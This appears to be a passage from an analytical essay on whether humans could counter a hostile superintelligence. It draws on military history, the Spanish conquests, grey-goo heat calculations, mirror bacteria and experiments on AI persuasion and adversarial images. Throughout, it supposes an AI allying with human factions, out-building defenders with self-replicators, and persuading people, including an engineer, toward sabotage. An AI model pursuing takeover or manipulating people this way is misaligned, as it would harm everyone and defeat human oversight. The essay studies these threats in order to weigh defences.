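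In *On Flexibility* (2011), Finkel argues that armies rely too much on intelligence and on predicting the next battlefield, given how common surprise is in war. He would rather they prepared to recover from surprise, with varied equipment, commanders who can improvise, and quick ways to spread lessons. According to a review by Marcus (2014), the book examines seven cases. Armies recovered in four, including Germany's response to the Soviet T-34 tank and Israel's to Egyptian missiles, and failed in three, including France's defeat by German armoured forces in 1940 and the Soviet campaign in Afghanistan.

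Finkel chose the cases to illustrate flexibility and its absence, so four out of seven isn't a success rate. He also grades recovery on the battlefield, not victory in the war. Germany recovered from the T-34 and still lost the war. France failed to recover within about six weeks, and by then it was too late to adapt. Still, the cases support a modest conclusion that bears directly on PauseAI's argument: defenders have often survived weapons they didn't foresee, provided they had time to study them and an organisation that could act on what they learned.

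### Does the balance ever change?

Maxwell Tabarrok's 2023 essay makes a much broader claim. He argues that the offence-defence balance has barely moved through several technological revolutions, so anyone who expects AI to upset it has a lot to prove. He uses three sets of data:

- The price of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor taken over the world.
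- The share of the world's population that dies in war each year shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013.
- The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks.

His tentative explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold the territory it takes, and a gang of hackers needs good security of its own. If everyone needs both attack and defence, a technology that makes attack easier may not change who is stronger.

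Militaries have sometimes worried that an enemy would copy their new weapons. Before Germany's first gas attack at Ypres in 1915, a German army commander worried that the Allies would copy the gas and benefit from the prevailing westerly wind. The British later launched 150 of the war's 220 gas-cloud attacks, although at their first, in September 1915, the wind was nearly calm and their own gas injured more than 2,600 of their men. In the Second World War, Britain knew that its bombers could confuse German radar by dropping strips of foil, but it waited more than a year, until 1943, to use the method because Germany might use it too.

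The data are less convincing. The graph of war deaths uses a logarithmic scale, on which most years fall between about 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people. With today's population, that range is about 80,000 to 8 million deaths a year. The genome series is weak for a different reason: when Tabarrok wrote, small groups had been able to afford to read a genome for only about eight years.

More fundamentally, none of the three series measures the balance. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that strong defences can produce long wars with enormous casualties, as in the First World War, and suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1%. This suggests a long-run gain for conquerors, but territory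 is also an imperfect measure. The number of independent states has more than doubled since 1945, and few people would attribute that to better defensive weapons.

People also adjust to the offence-defence balance, which can hide changes in it. Suppose merchants stop putting goods online once they expect thieves to take more than 2% of them. Losses will then stay near 2% whether theft is easy or hard, and only the amount of trade will change. Encryption seems to be a real case. A few centuries ago, a government had a decent chance of reading its rivals' coded letters by hiring one expert. In the Second World War, it took teams of brilliant codebreakers, and success was uncertain. Today anyone can download free software whose encryption probably no government can break, though a spy may still trick the user or steal the device. This was a very large shift towards defence, and much of online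 commerce depends on encryption. Tabarrok's series on cyberattacks doesn't show the shift, because people would have put fewer valuable things online without good encryption.

Encryption counts against both Tabarrok's claim that the offence-defence balance is stable and the assumption that new technology favours attackers. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, was at least as unforeseen as the attacks it stopped. Before the 1970s, most people who thought about it believed it was impossible.

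*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* also objects that long-run stability doesn't protect individual societies. An attacker needs an advantage only for long enough to win, and many societies have disappeared while the world average stayed much the same. An AI also might not have to defend against its own weapons. If it no longer needed human labour, it could make the air unbreathable at little risk to itself. Tabarrok's explanation therefore applies less well to a superintelligence that can maintain its own machines than to rival states, whose people breathe the same air.

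The same post notes that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600, even though the typical year has not. A commenter suggests that this is partly because wars have become more connected, and not only because weapons have become more destructive. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the world total, because other regions were fighting at other times or not at all. By the twentieth century, most of the great powers fought at once. More connected wars would also increase the risk of extinction.

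### The Spanish conquests

The conquests of Mexico and Peru are probably the closest recorded history comes to the cavalry of 1825 facing a modern army. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell within two and a half years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. The invaders had steel, horses, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, none of which the defenders had seen before.

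Spanish weapons mattered in the conquest of Mexico. By Spanish accounts, which may exaggerate, Cortés won several battles against much larger forces on his way to Tenochtitlan, before any epidemic had weakened his opponents. But his guns were slow to reload, and some of his men swapped their metal armour for Aztec quilted cotton. Their opponents came close to wiping out the Spaniards more than once, and in June 1520 the Aztecs drove them from the capital with heavy losses.

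Cortés survived because the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, chose to join him when they could have destroyed him. When he besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, all but a few per cent of his army was native. The Inca were also divided when Pizarro arrived, just after a civil war over the throne. In 1536 the Inca ruler Manco besieged the Spanish in Cuzco. They would probably have lost without their Andean allies, whose numbers grew from fewer than 1,000 to more than 4,000 during the siege.

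Cortés had far fewer resources than the Aztec empire when he landed, but he was useful enough to its enemies that they fought alongside him. This bears on the objection that a hostile AI would start with far fewer resources than governments, because an AI that could offer one country better weapons might find allies in the same way. Someone could have identified the defenders' divisions as a weakness beforehand, though, and reducing them would not have required any knowledge of steel or gunpowder.

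Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan after the Aztecs had expelled the Spanish and before the siege, and killed the new emperor. It may also have started the Inca civil war by killing an earlier emperor before Pizarro arrived. Over the following century, disease was the main cause of a population collapse that some historians put at around 90%. It is very hard to say how far the Spanish would have got without disease.

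Portuguese conquests in Asia offer a rough comparison with Spain's conquest of Mexico. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque took Hormuz, Goa and Malacca with small forces and good ships. The people he attacked had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans, and many of them had guns. He won ports and control of trade routes, but no empire the size of Mexico. Spain didn't always win in the Americas either. Juan Ponce de León died of a wound from his attempt to settle Florida, and the conquest of Yucatán took nearly twenty years and left much of the peninsula outside Spanish control.

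Smallpox is the best historical example of a harm that its victims could not have conceived. The Spanish brought it to Mexico but did not invent it or know what caused it. The Aztecs had no time to find a defence, and the first good one, vaccination, did not reach Mexico until 1804. PauseAI fears this kind of outcome from superintelligent AI. In West Africa, however, disease helped the defenders. Malaria and yellow fever, which nobody understood either, killed so many European soldiers that for centuries Europeans mostly stayed near the coast.

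The two sides in the Americas differed in knowledge and experience, but there is no reason to think they differed in intelligence. The defenders learned fast. The Aztecs fixed captured Spanish blades to long poles to use against horses. Within five years of Atahualpa's capture, Manco was fighting on horseback, and an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572. People can work out how to use a horse by watching someone ride it. People facing a superintelligence might have less time than Manco, and might not be able to learn its methods by watching.

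## Calculations about self-replicators that have not been built

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out what an atomic bomb would do five years before anyone exploded one. The American engineer Eric Drexler calls this kind of work exploratory engineering, which means using known physics to calculate the minimum that a machine could do before anyone can build it. Scientists have made similar calculations for two self-replicators, which are machines or organisms that copy themselves using materials around them. One is a machine about the size of a bacterium. The other is a bacterium whose molecules are mirror images of the ordinary ones.

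The physicist Richard Feynman gave an early example of the method in a 1959 lecture. He calculated that every book ever written would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide if each bit of information took up 100 atoms. He knew this was a safe estimate because DNA needs only about 50 atoms per bit. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lecture on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they think it holds up remarkably well. They report that a modern two-terabyte memory card holds 1/57 as much data as Feynman's cube would, in a storage element nearly five times as wide. People could learn from Feynman's calculation what physics allows, but not when engineers would achieve it.

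### Building with single atoms

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed using tiny arms to carry reactive molecules to exact positions and bond them there. Machines with enough of these arms could build copies of themselves, as well as other products from materials as strong as diamond. Drexler picked designs he could analyse, even when better ones probably existed. For example, the computer he designed uses sliding rods because their behaviour was easier to calculate in 1992 than that of electronics the same size.

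Living cells prove that microscopic self-replicators can exist. Many algae run on sunlight and double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes can assemble a huge variety of proteins by following genetic instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers could do much better. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so it misses designs that need several changes at once. Freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, always as parts of molecular machines. Proteins also hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.

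This is a good reason to expect that some machines could beat cells at some tasks, but the room for improvement varies. A machine could be much stronger than a bacterium without being much more efficient. The physicist Jeremy England calculated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than six times the minimum heat physically possible for something that grows as fast and is as durable.

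### Limits on eating the biosphere

Drexler warned in 1986 that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this possibility grey goo. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to quantify it. Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to digest all kinds of living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the machines down, the descendants of a single one could consume all life on Earth, which weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, in under three hours.

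Self-replicating machines that drifted on the wind from one place would take nearly a month to cover the Earth, although an attacker could release them in many places. The designs Freitas looked at contain far more sulphur than living things do. Collecting enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, unless engineers found a design that used less.

Heat is a more serious limit. The machines would give off waste heat, and the Earth can only get rid of extra heat by becoming warmer. Freitas used an estimate of Drexler's for designs that make no special effort to save energy, which is 100 million joules per kilogram. Applied to the whole biosphere, this gives

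5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ J/kg = 5 × 10²³ J.

If the Earth were 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun. At that rate it would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months, to lose the heat released by the self-replicators. Faster replicators would make the Earth hotter, and people would notice them sooner.

Freitas's estimate of twenty months is probably too long. Elsewhere in the paper, he calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assumes here. Machines with no other fuel couldn't release more than that, so by his method they could finish in about four months with the same 4°C of warming.

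Efficiency makes a much bigger difference. Drexler thinks machines might in theory waste only 0.1 million joules per kilogram, a thousandth of the figure Freitas mainly uses. The last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in the machines' food. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and doubted that early machines would be much more efficient than natural enzymes.

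This is a general problem with using exploratory engineering to plan a defence. An engineer who wants to show that a machine is possible makes pessimistic assumptions about its performance, such as Drexler's figure of 100 million joules. That figure is optimistic for a defender, who needs a safety margin and so has to assume that the attacker's machine will perform as well as physics allows.

Heat also doesn't slow the machines until near the end of their growth. In one of Freitas's examples, they reach about 50 million tonnes before heat limits them, after about 95 of the 109 doublings they need. This limit might keep them from eating the whole biosphere quickly, but 50 million tonnes of hostile machines could do enormous damage without eating much more. Freitas recognises this and treats machines that stop copying themselves and start destroying things as a more difficult case.

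### Finding the machines and stopping them

Freitas's first proposal was an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that can forage for themselves, though he would have allowed computer simulations. He also wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research programme on defences. Eventually, sampling devices would test soil, air and water for replicators.

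He proposed destroying the replicators with defensive machines that do not copy themselves. He thought defenders with equally good technology would have three advantages: they could build up a large stock beforehand, their machines would not have to spend effort on copying or hiding, and breaking a complicated machine is usually easier than making one. Only the first advantage would remain fully effective once the attacking machines had switched from copying themselves to destroying.

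One of his formulas comes close to an offence-defence balance for replicators. Let *B* be the mass of the attacking machines and *T* the time they take to copy themselves. Let *G* be the mass of the defending machines and *t* the time each takes to find and disable an attacker. The defenders can keep the attackers from increasing if

*G* ≥ (*t*/*T*) × *B*.

If copying takes 100 seconds and finding and disabling an attacker takes 10, the defenders need only a tenth of the attackers' mass. If finding and disabling an attacker takes 10,000 seconds, they need 100 times the attackers' mass. Freitas expects finding and disabling to take much less time than copying in most cases. That seems reasonable for a defender already next to its target, but searching could easily take longer than the fight.

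Freitas estimated that defenders would need about 10²¹ microscopic monitors to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Together the monitors would take up only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 0.1% of the power that people generate, but nobody can make them today. People without the technology could still use satellites to detect an attack under way, but they would have none of Freitas's machines to stop it. His reassuring conclusion therefore applies to opponents with similar technology, and much less to people facing a superintelligence that alone had developed replicators.

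### How fast could it happen?

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Freitas for a much more alarming conclusion, that machines living on air and sunlight could black out the sky in less than three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". The blackout claim is in his paper, where he calculates that airborne replicators could block all sunlight in about two days. With the instruments of 2000, people would first notice the replicators when they blocked 1% of sunlight, about three and a half hours before they blocked all of it.

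In Freitas's calculation, airborne self-replicators take their carbon from the air, so they don't consume the biosphere, though they would kill most plants if they blocked sunlight for long enough. Once they filled the sky, they would shade one another and their number would stop growing exponentially. They would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the atmosphere, and Freitas thinks defenders could catch up during that time. He imagines defenders releasing 88,000 tonnes of machines from a million sites to sweep the air with very fine nets about once a day.

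In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they no longer accept Freitas's numbers as a limit on speed. Drexler had assumed, to be cautious, that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. They write that this assumption is false and that it led Freitas to give his machines heavy shielding they might not need. They suggest that replicators starting from a single machine might need three hours or thirty days to consume the biosphere, but almost certainly not three years. They give no calculation for this range and cite no independent check of it.

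Their objection is sound, but it applies to only part of the paper. Shielding matters in the airborne case, where a smaller machine copies itself faster. Freitas also considered a version that could survive 100 broken chemical bonds, which was about a quarter smaller than the equivalent fragile one. If his formula still holds for a machine with no shield at all, the two days would fall to about 11 hours.

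Lighter shielding alone would not let self-replicators consume the biosphere in three hours, because the heat limit doesn't depend on shielding. By Freitas's method, releasing 10²³ joules over thirty days would warm the Earth by about 14°C. Releasing it in three hours would heat the surface to nearly 500°C, and wood can catch fire at about 230°C. To finish in three hours without boiling the biomass, the machines would have to waste less than 1 million joules per kilogram. Drexler thinks such efficiency is possible in theory, so three hours can't be ruled out.

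### What being first is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the first AI to have such machines could use a lead of "mere months" to destroy all its competitors. The arithmetic of doubling shows why a lead could matter so much. Suppose a replicator starts at 10⁻¹⁵ kg, roughly the mass of a bacterium, and grows to 10¹⁵ kg. The number of doublings it needs is

log₂(10¹⁵ / 10⁻¹⁵) = log₂(10³⁰) ≈ 100.

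A defender who has the same replicator as the attacker but starts ten doublings later will have 1/1,024 (1/2¹⁰) as many copies for as long as both keep doubling. The length of that delay depends on the replicator's doubling time. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper from the University of Maryland, suggests that replicators might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares take a doubling time of an hour from Drexler's work, and slower algae typically double in a day.

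| Doubling time | Time for 100 doublings | Lead that makes one side 1,024 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 25 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 1 hour | about 4 days | 10 hours |
| 1 day | 100 days | 10 days |

Freitas's formula shows that if the attackers double every hour and outweigh the defenders by 1,024 to 1, each defending machine has to find and disable an opponent every 3.5 seconds just to keep the attackers' numbers steady.

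The advantage goes to whichever side starts first, whether attacker or defender. A defender that starts ten doublings early outnumbers the attacker 1,024 to 1. When neither side has a lead, the formula's ratio of *t* to *T* determines whether attack or defence is easier.

A stockpile can also make up for a late start. A defender with 1,000 tonnes of machines ready is about 70 doublings ahead of an attacker who starts with 10⁻¹⁵ kg. At one doubling an hour, the attacker would take almost three days to match that mass. Each side eventually stops growing when it runs out of energy or materials. A late starter could then catch up, but only if the leader had left it energy and materials to grow with.

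Self-replicators would probably give rival states a reason to strike early. *Nanotechnology and International Security* estimates that a country's disadvantage roughly doubles with each generation of replicators it misses, and that an imbalance of only a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. Two countries with nearly equal technology would both be afraid to wait. A large lead is unlikely, according to the paper, because research is spread across many countries and developing the technology a few years early would be very expensive. But a small lead in research could become a very large lead in production. With hourly doubling, a country one month ahead could complete 700 doublings, seven times as many as it needed, before its rival made the first machine.

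A country might still hesitate to use such a lead against an enemy with nuclear weapons, which, according to the paper, will probably remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology is very advanced. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list post about Freitas's paper, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for providing hard numbers but had "a number of concerns". Another contributor, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that countries would use the technology to make better fighter aircraft and huge numbers of nuclear weapons well before microscopic machines fought each other. Freitas could therefore be right in every detail and there could still be no safe path to nanotechnology.

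A superintelligence might well develop replicators before people did. People would then be at a serious disadvantage, even though Drexler described this weapon in 1986.

### Could anyone build one?

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, made the best-known objections to Drexler's machines. In 2001 he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanorobots "are simply not possible in our world". His first reason was that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling five to fifteen atoms at once, and there isn't enough room for that many tiny fingers. His second was that atoms would stick to the fingers, so a machine often couldn't let go of them in the right place.

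Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reply that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single finger brings the other to it. Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a tip fine enough to move individual atoms. Freitas and Merkle add that ordinary chemistry could make larger building blocks, so the machine wouldn't have to handle every atom separately. Sticking makes some reactions fail, but that doesn't show that it makes all of them fail. Ribosomes join amino acids in a precise order without either problem.

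These replies are good answers to the claim that such machines are impossible. To defend that claim, Smalley would have had to rule out every design, including ones nobody has thought of. But ribosomes are weaker evidence that Drexler's own machines would work, because they make flexible chains in water, whereas he wants to build stiff structures out of materials like diamond.

At the scale of molecules, water constantly jostles everything and surfaces stick together. Evolution has produced machines that take advantage of these conditions, and the physicist Richard Jones expects useful nanotechnology to copy them. He also points out that the surface of a tiny diamond sphere can rearrange itself into graphite. He argues that Drexler's machines would have almost no economic importance if they worked only when cold and in a vacuum. Drexler's supporters answer that a machine could have a vacuum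 inside it, that hydrogen atoms can stabilise the surface of a diamond fragment, and that microscopes already position atoms precisely at room temperature.

More recent critics raise other problems. Without water, a machine's internal parts might clump together. Bacteria may already use most of the chemistry that works at ordinary temperatures, in which case a new replicator would have no great advantage over the bacteria it competes with for food. One critic used Drexler's own figures for energy loss to calculate that thermal motion would move the rods in Drexler's computer by about 0.7 nanometres, roughly enough to make it fail. Defenders reply that the number of obstacles overstates the difficulty, because one design change might avoid several of them. This is a fair point, but such a design would also need new calculations, and Freitas's numbers might not apply to it.

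Researchers can place individual atoms in the laboratory, but building a replicator would be far harder. In 1989, researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. At one atom a minute, assembling the 70 million atoms in Freitas's simplest machine would take 133 years. Freitas instead assumed an arm that makes a million placements a second.

Supporters' forecasts have also been too optimistic. Freitas and Merkle noted that 45 years passed between the first hand-operated replicator large enough to see and the first automatic one. Adding 45 years to the date of early experiments in assembling living amoebas from parts, they suggested that the first molecular assembler might arrive between 2015 and 2019, though they said the schedule depended heavily on funding. *Nanotechnology* (1995), a web page updated in July 2026, says that molecular technology has "very much not developed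 along Drexlerian lines". Its author, who once found Drexler's vision convincing, notes that even people Drexler inspired have ended up with wetter, messier projects that look more like chemistry.

The slow progress is good evidence that people won't build these machines soon. It is weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence could build them, because nobody knows whether the work has been slow for lack of money and ideas or because the machines can't work. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle oppose banning the research because they think a ban would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups that might develop defences.

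### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about mirror bacteria. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. On its own, with nutrients it could use, it would function just as well as the ordinary bacterium it was modelled on. Evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

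In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that nobody should make a mirror organism. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, experts on immunity, ecology and plant biology, and some researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Most were sceptical of the danger when they began. They thought that creating mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances.

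The main worry about mirror bacteria is that immune systems may fail to detect them, because immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and those shapes would be reversed. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that the immune system uses to identify a microbe, and they don't reliably trigger antibody production. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small gaps in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally kills them. If it couldn't kill mirror bacteria, they might multiply inside people, animals and plants even without any special ability to infect them.

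Mirror bacteria might also have few natural enemies. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using some common nutrients, because many of those also come in left- and right-handed forms. But other nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many environments contain enough of these for mirror versions of common bacteria to grow. The researchers couldn't rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

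They considered several countermeasures, including mirror-image antibiotics, resistant crops, and mirror-image viruses that would attack the bacteria. Some of these might work locally, as might air filters and other general protections. But nobody could deploy them throughout the world's forests, soils and oceans before the bacteria had spread and evolved. Freitas's plan for stopping airborne replicators avoids this problem by assuming that defenders have a million release sites and machines that can sweep the whole atmosphere in a day.

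Adamala and colleagues also doubted that built-in safeguards would be enough. Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on a substance found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and somebody could deliberately remove it once the organism existed. The group therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It asked funders not to support attempts to create them, and wanted restrictions on making complete sets of mirror genes or proteins. It would not restrict most work on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

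### After the warning

After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Some of the Science authors reported this in Think Global Health later that year and added that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. The US National Academies had begun an independent study, and the authors were planning further meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore.

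But the halt is voluntary, and a law would raise difficult questions. The authors acknowledged that it was unclear where to draw the line between useful mirror molecules and parts of a mirror cell, or how anyone would enforce it. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and warns that progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing the technology closer.

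By the autumn of 2026, the discussion had spread well beyond the original group. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General warned that mirror cells could in some scenarios be catastrophic. In July, RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating them anywhere, and an international conference met in Singapore on 28 September. The same report mentions a doubt raised by British scientific advisers, that the mirror structure that helps a bacterium evade the immune system might also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells.

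Experiments on separate mirror molecules can't fully resolve that doubt about how much harm the bacteria would do. The obvious test would be to make a mirror bacterium, which the scientists want to prevent. Adamala and colleagues instead suggest studying how mirror molecules interact with immune systems and developing ways to detect the bacteria, neither of which requires making one.

### Why the two analyses deserve different confidence

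The case that mirror bacteria could exist is much stronger than the case for Drexler's machines. Ordinary bacteria already work, and a mirror copy would work in the same way. Drexler's machines have no comparable model, and chemists still disagree about whether their parts would function. Mirror bacteria would still require a major advance, because nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. The warning about mirror life also came from a large group with relevant expertise, including some who had earlier hoped to create it themselves. Freitas wrote his paper alone, and his estimate of how quickly the machines could consume the biosphere depends on a figure for waste heat that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

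If both technologies existed, though, Freitas's calculation would be easier to trust than a prediction about mirror bacteria. Once someone had measured how much heat a replicator wasted, they could use well-tested physics to estimate how much a given number of replicators would warm the Earth. No similar calculation can predict how a mirror bacterium would spread through an ecosystem, because that depends on thousands of species whose defences nobody has tested against it.

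Freitas knew about a technology in advance and proposed a defence, whereas Adamala and colleagues concluded that no defence against mirror bacteria would be good enough. People predicted these bacteria at least a decade early, but would probably still be at a severe disadvantage if somebody released them. The early warning gave people a chance to stop anyone from making the bacteria. A hostile superintelligence would ignore an agreement among scientists, but it would still need a laboratory and unusual ingredients. If it had to buy the ingredients from somebody else, the monitoring of orders that Adamala and colleagues suggest could catch both it and human buyers.

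## Experiments on influencing human brains

PauseAI's other example, small machines that influence brains, is harder to analyse in advance than a self-replicator. Nobody has a rule, like the one for waste heat, for how much a sentence, a picture or a pulse of energy can change what a person does. A superintelligence is therefore more likely to surprise people with ways to influence minds than with new chemistry.

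Researchers have tried several ways of influencing brains, and their results show at least roughly how strong each method is today and what it requires.

### Words

Persuasion doesn't require a device near the brain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, paid online volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a non-political chat with an AI. They didn't tell volunteers whether their partner was human. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

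The human side had every encouragement. The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. Most of them later came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI moved people about 13 points towards the proposal. The human results were:

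| Persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the debaters' own experiment, so its two figures add up to slightly more than those in the other rows.) The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately, and the best persuader still fell 4 points short of the AI.

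Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, volunteers were almost no more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

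This is far from strong uncontainability. A debater who read the AI's transcripts could see why it won, but she couldn't type as fast. The method is also limited by how fast people read. The AI's replies in a typical conversation came to about 1,900 words, which would take most adults around eight minutes to read. They could not have read twice as much in 14 minutes.

A larger trial by many of the same researchers also found that information works best. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Models told to offer facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their messages to each participant added less than half a point on average.

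In that trial, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. If the trend continued, a millionfold increase would add about 9.5. That isn't a safe forecast, though, because two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

 

Neither figure covers a superintelligence that found a new way to persuade, because the trend describes only methods the models already use.

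The effects also fade. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked volunteers for their opinions again, and 2,782 answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the 2025 trial, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Repeated conversations might make up for this. If somebody talked to an AI once a month, each conversation moved them 13 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survived each month, the total shift just after each conversation would level off at 13/(1 − 0.4), or about 22 points. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations add up like this.

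The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting volunteers give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with volunteers who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser from a firm with years of experience raising money for the charity gave about 7p more on average, and those who talked to an AI gave about 21p more. When volunteers got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. It is unclear whether an AI that can increase small donations could also persuade an engineer to commit sabotage.

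### Images

Very slight changes to the pixels of a photograph, in a carefully calculated pattern, can make an image-recognition program mistake an elephant for a clock. People who look at the altered photograph still see an elephant, perhaps with some faint noise.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such changes influence people too. They showed volunteers two versions of one picture side by side, with no time limit, and asked questions such as which omelette looked more like a cat. They had altered one version to push programs towards "cat" and the other towards something else. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments of this general kind.

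The weakest alteration changed each colour in a pixel by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. At that strength, people in the experiment with two competing alterations chose the version the programs favoured 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A program that had played no part in designing the alterations chose it 85% of the time. Stronger alterations had a larger effect on people, but even then people rarely mistook what the picture showed. The bias appeared when the picture gave people no other reason to prefer one answer, whereas most important decisions do give them other reasons.

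*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found less agreement between people and machines. In its five experiments, people seldom gave an image the same label as the machine, and agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answers. Choosing a label is a harder test than comparing two nearly identical pictures, so both results could be right. If so, the influence on people is real but very weak.

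Researchers can get much larger effects on neurons if they can record from the brain first. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) showed each of three macaques ordinary pictures and recorded activity at about ten sites in a part of the brain that processes complex images. Overnight, they fitted a computer model of the visual system to those sites and used it to design faint changes to new pictures, meant to raise activity at some sites without changing it at the others.

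The experiment largely worked. At one site, ordinary pictures produced between 54 and 294 nerve impulses a second, and the altered pictures produced 514 on average. In tests of more complicated targets, the intended change was about two and a half times as large as the unwanted ones. The researchers also used a series of pictures to produce activity that spelled "MIT" when plotted on a chart.

This method comes closer than persuasion to what PauseAI describes, because a viewer might not notice anything odd. But the model predicted that no single alteration would work on every picture, so each picture needed its own. The researchers also had to record from the same neurons they wanted to influence. An attacker targeting strangers would need a model that worked on brains nobody had measured, and would also have to know which visual neurons to excite to produce a particular decision. Nobody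 knows which neurons those are, and the answer may differ from person to person.

### Devices

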